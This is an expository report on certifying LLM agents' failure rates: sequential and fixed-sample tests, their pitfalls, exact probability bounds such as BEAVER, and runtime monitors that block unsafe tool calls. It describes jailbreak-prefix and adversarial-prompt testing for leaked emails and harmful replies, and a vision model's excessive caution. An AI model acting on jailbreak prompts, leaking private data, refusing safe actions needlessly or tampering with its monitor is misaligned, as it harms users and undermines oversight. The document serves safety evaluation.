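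The stopping limits are approximate. Wald proved that the true probability of each error can slightly exceed its target, here 5.3% instead of 5%, but that the sum of the two probabilities cannot exceed the sum of the targets. In practice, the error rates tend to be lower than their targets. Legay and Delahaye cite an example with targets of 20% and 10% in which 10,000 simulated tests gave error rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%.

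The placement of the indifference region matters more to a buyer than these small deviations. With the region centred on 0.99, the test doesn't limit the chance of accepting an agent that fails 1.4% of the time, even though that agent breaks a 1% requirement. A buyer who wants protection against failure rates of 1% or more should set p1 to 0.99, which puts the whole region on the compliant side. If p0 stays at 0.995, acceptance then takes 585 successes without a failure, and each failure adds about 138 to the number required. A supplier who is confident that its agent is much better can propose p0 = 0.999, which reduces the successes needed without a failure to 326 but increases the number added by each failure to about 254.

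*Interactive comparison of hypothesis tests for statistical model checking* (de Boer, Reijsbergen and Scheinhardt, 2015) sorts tests by what can go wrong when p is close to the threshold. Wald's test may give wrong verdicts more often than its stated error limit allows. Tests that build a confidence interval around the estimate may end without a verdict. A third group stays within its error limit for any value of p, but may take a very long time to finish. In one of the paper's simulations, at the edge of an indifference region, two tests from this third group averaged around 40,000 samples. None of the model-checking tools compared in the paper offered a test from this group, and most did not let users choose a test. A verdict from one of these tools may therefore carry a weaker guarantee than its user assumes.

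### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Contracts often suit a simpler plan, in which the parties agree on a number of runs n and count the failures x. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, turns these into exact limits on the failure probability. The one-sided upper limit is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of exactly α. Any higher failure probability would make so few failures even less likely. Here α is the allowed chance of accepting an agent that breaks the requirement, the error that Younes and Simmons call β. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses these limits to decide whether to change the instructions of a model that grades answers, gives the formula as

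```
upper limit = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; x + 1, n − x)
```

where Beta⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistical software includes. The beta distribution is only a device for doing the calculation and does not express a prior belief about the agent.

With no failures, the formula reduces to 1 − α^(1/n). Requiring this to be at most the allowed failure rate, for which θ now stands, gives the zero-failure rule:

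```
n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − θ)
```

At 95% confidence, this comes to 299 runs for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the limit, which is why sceptics consider very low failure rates untestable.

The rule keeps the number of runs low for the buyer, but it is risky for the supplier because a single failure ends the test. If the parties agree beforehand to allow some failures, the test needs more runs, but a good agent is more likely to pass. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the first options are as follows.

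| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

To give that agent a 95% chance of passing, the parties would need about 3,140 runs, with up to 22 failures allowed. Wald's test with the same error limits would take a little over half as many runs on average. The supplier can also improve its chances by building an agent that fails much less often than the contract permits. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01% passes the 299-run test 97% of the time.

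A buyer cannot always choose the number of runs. They may have only the logs of last quarter's conversations and no way to produce more. Legay and Delahaye call this situation "black-box", whereas papers on language models usually use the term to mean that a tester can query the model but not look inside it. A sequential test is unsuitable here because it may require runs that the buyer cannot supply. The Clopper-Pearson limit still works if the recorded runs are independent, but the buyer has to accept whatever limit the logs support. For instance, one failure in 300 conversations gives a limit of about 1.6% on the failure rate.

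All these figures assume that the checker is always right. They also apply only to the distribution that supplied the requests, and failure rates can be very different on another. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a cut-off was chosen on one set of questions to hold errors to 20%, but with that cut-off Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, erred on about half of another set.

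### Stopping when the results look good

A fixed plan's guarantee holds only if nobody changes the plan in response to the results. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure and decides to carry on to 473, because one failure in 473 would also satisfy the 1% limit. Either plan alone accepts an agent with a failure rate just above 1% about 5% of the time. The combination accepts it 7.6% of the time, because the extension gives the agent a second chance to pass by luck. If the tester is willing to go on to 628 runs after a second failure, the figure rises to 9.3%. The same thing happens when a tester watches the upper limit and stops as soon as it drops below 1%, which first happens after 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

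One remedy is for the parties to fix the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in writing, and treat the result as final. The other is to use a method that allows for repeated looks, such as Wald's test, which sets its limits for a tester who checks after every run. Statisticians have also developed "anytime-valid" intervals, which remain valid however often the tester checks, so the tester may stop at any time. These intervals are wider than Clopper-Pearson intervals for the same data. *CITE* (2026) applies anytime-valid inference to self-consistency, in which a language model answers the same question many times and the user takes the most common answer.

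Retesting makes a test result less reliable than extending the test does. A supplier that runs the 299-run test ten times on an agent with a 1% failure rate, using fresh requests each time, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the buyer. An engineer can do the same thing without any dishonesty by writing ten versions of the agent's instructions, testing each on 299 requests and shipping one that passed.

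One remedy is to choose a version using one set of requests, freeze it, and test only that version on requests that played no part in the choice. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, sets its thresholds on a tuning set, freezes them, and computes Clopper-Pearson limits on a separate certification set. Splitting the data this way can leave few cases in each set. One policy had no failures of a particular kind in 41 cases, but the upper limit on that failure rate was still 7%.

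The other remedy is to test every version but divide the allowed error among them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for N candidate prompts, giving each 1/N of the allowed error. The chance that any bad candidate passes is then at most the total allowed error, however the candidates are related. With ten versions of the refund agent, each would have to complete 528 runs without a failure instead of 299. The increase per version is modest because the number of runs depends only logarithmically on the allowed error, but the total comes to 5,280 runs, compared with 299 for testing one frozen version.

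### Counting related runs as separate evidence

The formulas also assume that runs are independent. Suppose a tester collects 30 customer messages and runs the agent ten times on each. If none of the 300 runs fails, the zero-failure rule seems to support a limit of 1%. Now suppose the blind-spot agent from the previous section has a larger blind spot, covering 5% of messages, so it fails at five times the permitted rate. The chance that none of the 30 messages falls in the blind spot is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so the test accepts this agent about one time in five. With 300 different messages, the chance would be less than one in a million.

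Survey statisticians calculate the loss from m, the number of runs per message, and ρ, the correlation between two runs on the same message. The variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For an agent that fails at random, ρ is 0 and all 300 runs count. For the blind-spot agent, ρ is 1 and the runs count as 30, which can't support a limit lower than 9.5%. At ρ = 0.5, they count as about 55. The tester doesn't know ρ in advance, and a test without failures gives no information about it.

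Related runs can be hard to recognise. A team that asks a language model for fifty paraphrases of each real complaint gets less than fifty times as much evidence. Several requests from one customer are also related, as are all the conversations on an afternoon when the identity service is down.

The safest remedy is to draw each request independently from the input distribution and run the agent on it once. A tester who has already run the agent several times on each message can count each message as one trial and record a failure if any of its runs failed. In the example, this gives 30 trials. The resulting upper limit applies to the share of messages that produce at least one failure in ten attempts. That share is never smaller than the average failure rate, so the limit is also valid for the average, though it may be far too high.

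Independence also depends on the test software. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a language for writing such tests, requires the external tools in a test to be stateless and immutable. A stateless tool carries nothing over from one run to the next, so a model acting as judge needs a fresh session for each run and no cached replies. An immutable tool responds to a given input with the same probabilities throughout the test. An agent that remembers earlier customers isn't stateless unless the tester resets its memory between runs, and a model isn't immutable if its vendor updates it during the test.

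### Certificates for language models

A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with various partners, has applied fixed-sample limits to language models in a series of papers. They call a pair of limits on the probability of a desirable response, for a stated distribution of prompts and at a stated confidence, a certificate. The earliest paper, *QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), examined how well models understand what they read, and the three published a later version as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). They generate prompts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between items. A program picks a random connected piece of the graph and turns it into a question. With a medical graph, it might pick a drug, a disease that the drug treats and a second disease for which it is dangerous, and ask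 which drug fits both descriptions. The graph contains the answer, so responses are easy to check, and the program can generate far more questions than a fixed exam contains.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, which compares a model's responses to a set of prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, such as whether an engineer is male or female. For each sample, LLMCert-B adds the same random prefix to every prompt in the set. The prefixes come from three distributions: random sequences of tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts designed to get round a model's safety training), and small changes to a jailbreak's internal numerical representation. Because each distribution is fixed, the certificate bounds how often prefixes drawn from it elicit biased responses, but does not cover someone who searches for the most effective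 prefix.

LLMCert-T, described in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), is the closest to the refund agent. It tests whether an agent picks the right tool from a pool, using tasks from a public benchmark. Its standard design pools 1,000 trials over five random seeds and reports a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of success. This limit can show that an agent falls short of a requirement, but not that it complies. To show compliance, a supplier needs a lower limit, which can be calculated from the same 1,000 trials. At best, with no failures, they would support a claim that the agent succeeds at least 99.7% of the time.

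Lumos, first released in December 2025, is meant to replace the separate scripts behind such certificates. The tester writes a short program that draws a random scenario from a graph, turns it into a prompt, runs the model and returns true or false. The first line specifies the allowed error, the number of samples and the statistical method. Several entries in the refund rule's table become lines of code that another party can read. One program, which re-creates an earlier test of conversational safety, explicitly defines the unit of trial as a whole conversation of three related harmful questions, which counts as a success only if all three replies are safe.

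For the paper's new results, Chaudhary and colleagues tested how well two small open models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, answered questions about images of simulated road scenes in clear weather and heavy rain, with 200 samples for each combination. The 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer were as follows.

| Question | Model | Clear | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
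| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Differences this large leave no doubt that rain affects the answers, despite a small flaw in the reporting. The paper gives Qwen2-VL's score for right turns in clear weather as 83.2%, which no whole number of successes out of 200 can produce. But 200 samples are too few to certify a good system. Even if all 200 answers were correct, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend down to about 98.2%.

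The 3–10% result, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe as a critical safety failure, shows excessive caution, which is not the most dangerous fault in the table. The road in these scenes is always clear, so the correct answer is always "yes", and in the example they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. Both models also did better in rain on the question about stopping, as one would expect if rain made them more cautious. Llava's 19–30% on that question in clear weather is more worrying. In one case, it advised driving on towards a plainly visible barrier. The stopping test mixes scenes with and without a barrier, so its interval doesn't separate missed barriers from needless stops. A buyer would want a separate requirement for each.

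A second experiment shows that results can depend heavily on exactly which probability is measured. Chaudhary and colleagues placed random jailbreak prefixes before text from a collection of company emails and tested whether models would reveal private addresses. When they sampled one response per prompt, the intervals for the probability of keeping the address private were 94–99% for both Llama-3.2 (3B) and Qwen-3 (4B). They then used the verifier Beaver to calculate limits on the probability over all the responses a model could generate to each of 50 prompts. Averaged over ten specifications, the limits were 39–90% for Llama and 52–76% for Qwen. The researchers attribute the gap to the settings that control how a model picks its words, because sampled responses reflect only the default settings. The first result is therefore the relevant one for a company that fixes those settings in its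 requirement, but it is far too optimistic if anyone can change them.

### The cost of a run

Chaudhary and colleagues found that waiting for the model took 99% of the computing time in their tests. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (July 2026), Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues measured how much computing time a language model adds to statistical model checking. They used the Schelling model, a social science simulation in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Agents normally count similar neighbours with a line of code, but in this version one agent read short descriptions of its neighbours and had a language model classify them through tool calls.

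Before the main experiment, they tested four sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on the classification task. The two smallest made errors or got stuck. The two larger ones passed every check, and the smaller of those two ran faster. They then estimated the average share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, requiring 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1. Twenty simulations were enough for both the standard version and the version with the language model. The standard version took about 2 seconds in total. The language-model version took 8,917 seconds, because each simulation called the model 61 times at about 7.3 seconds a call.

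The two versions behaved alike, but the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. The grid held around 320 agents, so one agent's own satisfaction changes the share by about 0.3 percentage points, while the intervals could be up to 10 points wide. Twenty simulations were enough because the average share varied little from one simulation to the next, but that number does not apply to measuring a failure rate. At the same speed, about 446 seconds per simulation, the 299 runs for a 1% limit would take 37 hours one after another, and the 2,995 runs for a 0.1% limit would take more than 15 days. Because the runs are independent, a tester with twenty machines could finish the longer test in less than a day, using the same total amount of computing.

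Limiting the failure rate of individual messages multiplies the number of conversations needed. Younes and Simmons note that when a formula has one probability nested inside another, the expected total is the product of the two sample sizes, so 300 messages with 300 runs each would need 90,000 conversations. They did not consider this a problem in practice, because such formulas rarely have more than one level of nesting and their simulated runs took little computation. At 7.3 seconds per model call and ten calls per conversation, 90,000 conversations would take 76 days on one machine.

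## The case for computing the probability from the model itself

A tester who samples replies is estimating a number that the model's token probabilities already determine. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the model produces that reply 36% of the time. The probabilities of all the replies that satisfy a condition add up to the exact success probability for that prompt. Advocates of this approach argue that anyone who can read the token probabilities should use them to calculate the success probability. A calculation has no sampling error, and it can reveal an unlikely failure before it appears in a sample.

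The probability is easiest to calculate when the tester knows the forbidden reply in advance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how readily models reproduce their training text. They calculated from a single forward pass (one run of the neural network) over a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B, given the start of the passage, reproduces the rest exactly about 14% of the time. A tester who looked only at the model's most probable continuation would have missed this, because that continuation differs slightly from the book.

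Near-copies are harder to count, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with one or two tokens changed. Cooper and colleagues therefore used beam search, which follows only the most probable continuations, and added up the probabilities of the near-copies it found. For one passage, a search that took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples showed that the probability of a near-copy was at least about 1%. This lower bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Twenty samples would probably not have contained any near-copies.

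Beam search works well here because memorised text is probable and the tester knows what it looks like. Most forbidden replies can take many forms, so a tester must also track replies the search hasn't reached.

### Bounds from a partly explored tree

All possible replies to a prompt form a tree. It starts from the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and a reply is complete when the model produces an end token. The branches from any point divide that point's probability among them, so the tips of a partly explored tree have a total probability of 1. Each tip is a complete reply that satisfies the condition, a complete reply that violates it, or an incomplete reply. The success probability is at least the total probability of the satisfying tips, and at most that total plus the probability of the incomplete ones.

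Suppose the refund agent has only three tokens, `check`, `pay` and `end`, and writes its plan for an unverified customer as a single reply. The reply violates the condition if `pay` comes before `check`. At each step, the tester takes the most probable unresolved tip. If the tip is a complete reply, the tester checks it against the condition. Otherwise, the tester expands it with a forward pass.

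| Step | Tip | Probability | Result | Bounds on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | Expands to `check` 0.88, `pay` 0.08, `end` 0.04 | 0–1 |
| 2 | `check` | 0.88 | Expands to `check pay` 0.66, `check end` 0.22 | 0–1 |
| 3 | `check pay` | 0.66 | Expands to `check pay end` 0.66 | 0–1 |
| 4 | `check pay end` | 0.66 | Satisfies | 0.66–1 |
| 5 | `check end` | 0.22 | Satisfies | 0.88–1 |
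| 6 | `pay` | 0.08 | Expands to `pay end` 0.06, `pay check` 0.02 | 0.88–1 |
| 7 | `pay end` | 0.06 | Violates | 0.88–0.94 |
| 8 | `end` | 0.04 | Satisfies | 0.92–0.94 |

After four forward passes, only `pay check` is unresolved. The tester can already be certain that the agent meets a requirement of 90% success and fails one of 99%, but has to explore further to determine whether it meets one of 93%.

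Because the condition is a safety property, the tester could have marked `pay` as a violation as soon as it appeared and gotten the exact answer, 0.92, after only three passes.

### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), from the same Illinois group that developed Lumos, applies this procedure to full-size language models. As in the toy example, the verifier sorts replies into satisfying, violating and unresolved sets and always expands the most probable unresolved one. A real vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER discards the least likely tokens at each expansion and keeps the bounds valid by adding their probability to the upper bound.

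Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can use fewer forward passes than one that follows this rule. Any such verifier must expand every partial reply whose probability exceeds a tolerance set by the user, and the rule expands only those.

Even so, a different order of expansion can reach a verdict sooner. In the toy example, expanding `pay` straight after the empty reply would have shown in two passes, not four, that the agent falls short of 99%. The final interval can also be wider than the tolerance, because many replies that are each below the tolerance can add up to a large total probability. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model completing C and C++ code, a tolerance of 0.01 left an average gap of 0.39 between the bounds. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 narrowed the gap to 0.15 but took 28 times as many passes.

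The main experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A reply failed if it revealed an email address from a leaked company archive, contained code that matched a rule for insecure programming, or scored high on a toxicity classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if its success probability was below 0.9, safe if it was 0.9 or more, and open if the bounds on that probability did not show which. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity, and a batch of 300 took less than 25 minutes because many ran in parallel.

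The sampling verifier compared with BEAVER draws whole replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen. Over the five models together, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as the sampling verifier did on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on code. On email addresses, where a few likely replies account for most of the probability, the two found almost the same number of risky prompts, though sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

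The factor of 7.6 doesn't apply to the statistical tests in the previous section, which count failures and ignore the probabilities of individual replies. BEAVER used about 595 passes per toxicity prompt on Gemma-3-12B, enough to generate 18 full-length replies. Five toxic replies out of 18 would be enough to reject a success probability of 0.9 or more at 95% confidence, and an average prompt would have produced at least 12 toxic replies. An ordinary statistical test would therefore have caught most of these prompts too, with a small chance of error that BEAVER avoids.

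Certifying that failures are rare is harder. A prompt can be shown to meet a 1% limit only if its violating and unresolved replies have a combined probability of at most 0.01. In the code task, the tokens that BEAVER discarded had an average total probability of 0.024, which is already over that limit. But those runs used the model's full distribution, and most companies deploy a model with settings that exclude unlikely tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B with one such combination of settings, the average gap on code fell from 0.248 to 0.011 and the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9. A supplier should therefore verify the model with the settings it will use in deployment.

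Even a calculated probability can vary slightly from run to run. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran the same prompts while varying the other prompts running on the same processor. This changed the order of the arithmetic and, with it, the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 changed much less. Repeated BEAVER runs with identical settings classified between three and six of 300 prompts differently. The bounds are free of sampling error, but they apply only to one set of computed probabilities, so a prompt close to the threshold can be classified differently in another run.

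### From one prompt to many

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time, so to draw conclusions about a larger set of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 from it at random for each task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt, which mixed a made-up role with instructions such as not to refuse. They counted the risky prompts in the sample and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the larger set. This reintroduces sampling error, but only from the choice of prompts.

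At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the email task were risky for every model. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but its detailed results support it only for email addresses.

| Task | Lowest lower limit on the risky share | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 42.6% (Gemma-3-12B) | 48.2% (Qwen2.5-14B) |
| Insecure code | 27.1% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 45.9% (Llama-3.3-70B) |
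| Toxicity | 13.8% (Qwen3-4B) | 90.3% (Gemma-3-12B) |

The email figures describe a set of 10,000 prompts built from 50 requests and a single role, so they can't be extended to email leaks in general. The intervals also count open prompts as not risky, so the true risky share may be higher than their upper limits. To show compliance, a supplier has to count the prompts that BEAVER certified as safe and calculate a lower limit on their share.

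### Searching for harmful replies

If a model rarely fails, working through its replies from the most probable down wastes effort on harmless ones. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues instead steer the search towards harmful replies. They record the model's internal activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with harmful text. Their search favours partial replies that are probable and whose activations point in this direction, and it adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. They assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful, so the search can stop there and count every continuation as harmful.

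The bound holds even if the direction guides the search poorly, because it counts only replies the model can produce, each with a known probability. When asked for the ingredients of an explosive, Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful reply in the samples allowed by a budget of 1,000 tokens, and the statistical interval at the model's standard temperature ran from 0 to about 5%. With the same budget, the search found harmful replies with a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

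That is enough to refute an absolute "shall never" requirement, which any probability above zero violates, but not to show that a model breaks a 1% requirement. Where harm was common, the search gave a much weaker lower bound than sampling. When asked for ways to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 8.6% of samples, which supported a lower bound of 2.4%, while the search's lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Both bounds are valid, but only the one from sampling would show that the model breaks a 1% requirement.

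A lower bound on harm can never show that a model is safe. In the toy example, a tester who found `pay end` and nothing else would know that the agent fails at least 6% of the time. A tester who found no violations would know only that the failure probability is between 0 and 1, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain any number of failures. To rule them out, the tester also has to find replies that satisfy the requirement and add up their probabilities, which Nazeri and colleagues don't do.

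Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and gave it as many forward passes as BEAVER had used on each of 50 prompts. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 20 prompts as risky and BEAVER certified 47. A prompt counted as risky only if it failed more than 10% of the time, so the comparison favoured a method that accounts for most of the probability over one that looks for rare failures.

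### Bounded PCTL checking

BEAVER's checker gives one verdict on a finished reply. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, September 2025) turns part of the tree into a Markov chain to check PCTL formulas, including ones about the text before it is finished. Each state is a partial text with a score, for example for readability or the balance of male and female words. At each step, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen level or their number reaches a maximum. It sends all other tokens to one terminal state. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the formula holds.

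The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact only for the shortened process. Most of their gender bias tests kept at least 80% of the probability at each step, unless the cap of 15 tokens applied first. Over five tokens, this can leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability in the chain. A result of zero therefore means that none of the continuations the program kept contained biased text. The chains also grew quickly. A five-token chain from Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check.

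A later paper by the same three researchers, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), adds the missing probability to the upper bound, which gives a valid interval like BEAVER's. One of the systems tested was a very small model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans manufacturing operations. Its best-trained version got every test case right, and its average probability of producing a valid plan was between 0.974 and 1. Even for this model, the interval is too wide to show whether it meets a 1% failure limit.

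They also checked a rule on the order of operations, similar to the refund rule. In versions trained on at least a tenth of the data, no path that the program kept broke the rule. Spieker and colleagues note that the discarded paths could still contain a violation. But a result above zero does prove that the model can break the rule.

### What the calculation needs

All these methods need token probabilities. Developers can run BEAVER on their own models, and anyone can run it on an open-weight model or repeat someone else's calculation. A company that uses a model through a vendor's interface would have to ask the vendor to do the calculation.

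The prompt must also be fixed, because changing one word of the customer's message gives a different tree. The checker must also always give the same verdict on the same reply. A classifier meets this condition even if it is inaccurate, but a model acting as judge meets it only if it runs deterministically. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) shows how to extend the calculation by treating the prompt, the reply and the judge's interpretation all as random. Each reply then has its own tree of possible judgements, which makes the calculation even larger.

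Length is a more serious obstacle. BEAVER's experiments cut replies off at 16 or 32 tokens and treated them as complete, so insecure code on a later line didn't count. Models that reason before they answer often write thousands of tokens. Suppose even the most probable path through a long reply has an average probability of 0.9 per token. After 66 tokens, the path's probability is below 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there, and if no reply had ended by then, its bounds would still be 0 and 1.

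For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and calculate bounds only for the answer that follows it. They drew 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task. With one of their two models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Most of the uncertainty for those prompts therefore lies in the reasoning, which is sampled, so the results are again subject to sampling error.

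Reading the reasoning didn't reliably reveal the risk either. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still risky after 22% of chains for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the answer did not necessarily contradict the draft.

An agent's run also contains text that the model didn't write. The model's probabilities cover its request to the identity tool, but not the chance that the tool times out or what the customer types next. Including these events requires a model of the environment, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) show in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. They tested language models on small tasks such as crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares, where a written model of the environment gives the probability of slipping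 after each move. The language model saw only the current state and always made the same choice in it, because they fixed its random seed. Their software had no access to token probabilities, so they could not check a model that chooses at random.

A refund conversation has no such short list of states. The company could estimate how often the identity tool times out, but it would need something like a second language model playing the customer to assign probabilities to customers' messages. The tree would then contain both models' tokens, and the result would hold only for simulated customers.

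For the refund agent, the calculation is most useful at a single point in a conversation. The company could take a stored conversation with an unverified customer and calculate the probability that the agent's next action is a payment. This is feasible if the agent doesn't reason at length first, because a tool call is short and a program can check it. The calculation would also make a limit on individual messages much faster to verify. In the earlier example, testing 10,000 messages by sampling took three million conversations. BEAVER averaged about 0.4 seconds per prompt on the short email replies. At that speed, 10,000 messages would take little more than an hour, although a 1% limit would need a stricter tolerance. The result would cover only one action, but the refund rule covers the whole conversation, in which the agent may have twenty opportunities to pay too early.

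## The case for keeping absolute rules and enforcing them at run time

Sampling and calculation measure how often an agent breaks a rule, but a company could instead stop the agent from breaking it. A language model only produces text, including the text of its tool calls, and ordinary software carries those calls out. That software can block a refund unless the log contains a successful identity check, whatever the model writes. Engineers who favour this approach keep the words "shall never" in the requirement but apply them to the tool calls the software carries out instead of the text the model writes.

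This is a form of runtime verification, which checks a formal property against a run while it happens. A program called a monitor does the checking and may block an action. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, treats the language model as a component whose reasoning nobody can verify, and relies on a monitor to keep its observable behaviour within the rules. Similarly, in Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the model proposes actions, and a small, formally checked program determines whether they happen. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the commercial reason. One leaked patient database or irreversible payment can cause severe damage, so a cautious company wants to rule certain actions out, and a low average failure rate doesn't do that.

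### How a monitor works

When the model proposes a tool call, the monitor intercepts it before it runs. The monitor computes what the state would be if the call went ahead, using the log so far and, if necessary, the company's database. It evaluates the rule on that predicted state and either passes the call to the tool or blocks it. After an allowed call, it adds the tool's result to its record.

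For the refund rule, the monitor's record can be just a list of the accounts for which the identity tool has returned a success in this conversation.

| Step | Proposed call | Verified accounts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up an order | None | Allow |
| 2 | Refund $40 to account A | None | Block |
| 3 | Check identity for account A | None | Allow; the check succeeds |
| 4 | Refund $40 to account B | A | Block |
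| 5 | Refund $40 to account A | A | Allow |

Predicting the next state takes more work when a rule limits a total. If the agent may refund each customer at most $500 a month, the monitor has to add the proposed refund to the customer's earlier refunds that month and block the call if the sum is over $500. The conversation's log may not include those earlier refunds, so the monitor has to look them up.

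In the toy chain used earlier, 1% of runs go straight from the request to an unverified refund. A monitor blocks the refund call in those runs. The model still attempts the violation, but the probability of an unverified refund is zero, and the requirement becomes `P≤0 [not verified U refund]`. This requirement holds for any mix of customers, because the monitor's decision doesn't depend on what they write. The company has to verify a short deterministic program, which engineers can read, test and sometimes prove correct, instead of estimating a failure rate for this rule. Engineers also have to ensure that every route to the payment system passes through the monitor and that the agent cannot edit the monitor's record.

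### What one run can settle

A monitor observes one run at a time, usually before the run has finished, which limits the requirements it can evaluate. A single run can refute the claim that the agent never pays before checking identity, but a run without a violation doesn't confirm the claim for other runs. If a monitor blocks violations, the evidence that they cannot happen comes from the monitor's code, and a long record of runs without violations adds little.

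An unfinished run cannot show whether an agent will keep a promise with no deadline, such as eventually paying every valid claim, because the agent may still pay an outstanding claim or fail to pay a later one. Agent-C, the monitor presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by checking whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. If an agent has to close every file it opens, an open file is not yet a violation. When the agent tries to end the run, Agent-C checks the rule again on the assumption that no more tool calls will follow. It records an error if a file is still open, but doesn't close the file itself.

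One run cannot refute a requirement that the agent fail in at most 1% of runs, since an agent that meets this limit will still fail occasionally. A monitor can test a failure rate within one run only if the run is long and the same situation recurs. Suppose an agent handles refund requests one after another in a run that lasts all day. If it starts each request afresh, every request is a separate trial, and the monitor can test a limit of 1% of requests. An agent exactly at that limit has only about a 1.4% chance of failing three or more times in fifty requests, so three failures in the first fifty would be strong evidence that the agent exceeds it.

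The computer scientist Thomas Henzinger and colleagues have developed monitors for this situation in a series of papers on whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) models the system as a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities. Each time the chain returns to a state, the probabilities of its next move are the same, so a monitor can estimate them from one long run. A language-model agent fits this assumption only if its memory resets between requests. Otherwise, a skipped check may stay in its context and make it more likely to skip the next one.

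### AgentSpec, Agent-C and VeriGuard

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a situation to check for and a response. The refund rule might look like this:

```
rule @refund_needs_identity
trigger pay_refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The `check` line describes the forbidden situation, so the rule applies when `identity_verified` is false. The company would write `identity_verified` as an ordinary function that searches the log for a successful identity check on the same account. The response `stop` ends the task. Other responses can run a predefined action, refer the decision to a person, or prompt the model to reconsider.

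Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on household robots, driving software and agents that write and run code. When given hazardous household tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, the unmonitored agent carried out up to 79% of those in a category, and the monitored agent carried out none. Monitoring reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. In all eight driving scenarios, the rules kept the vehicle within the law.

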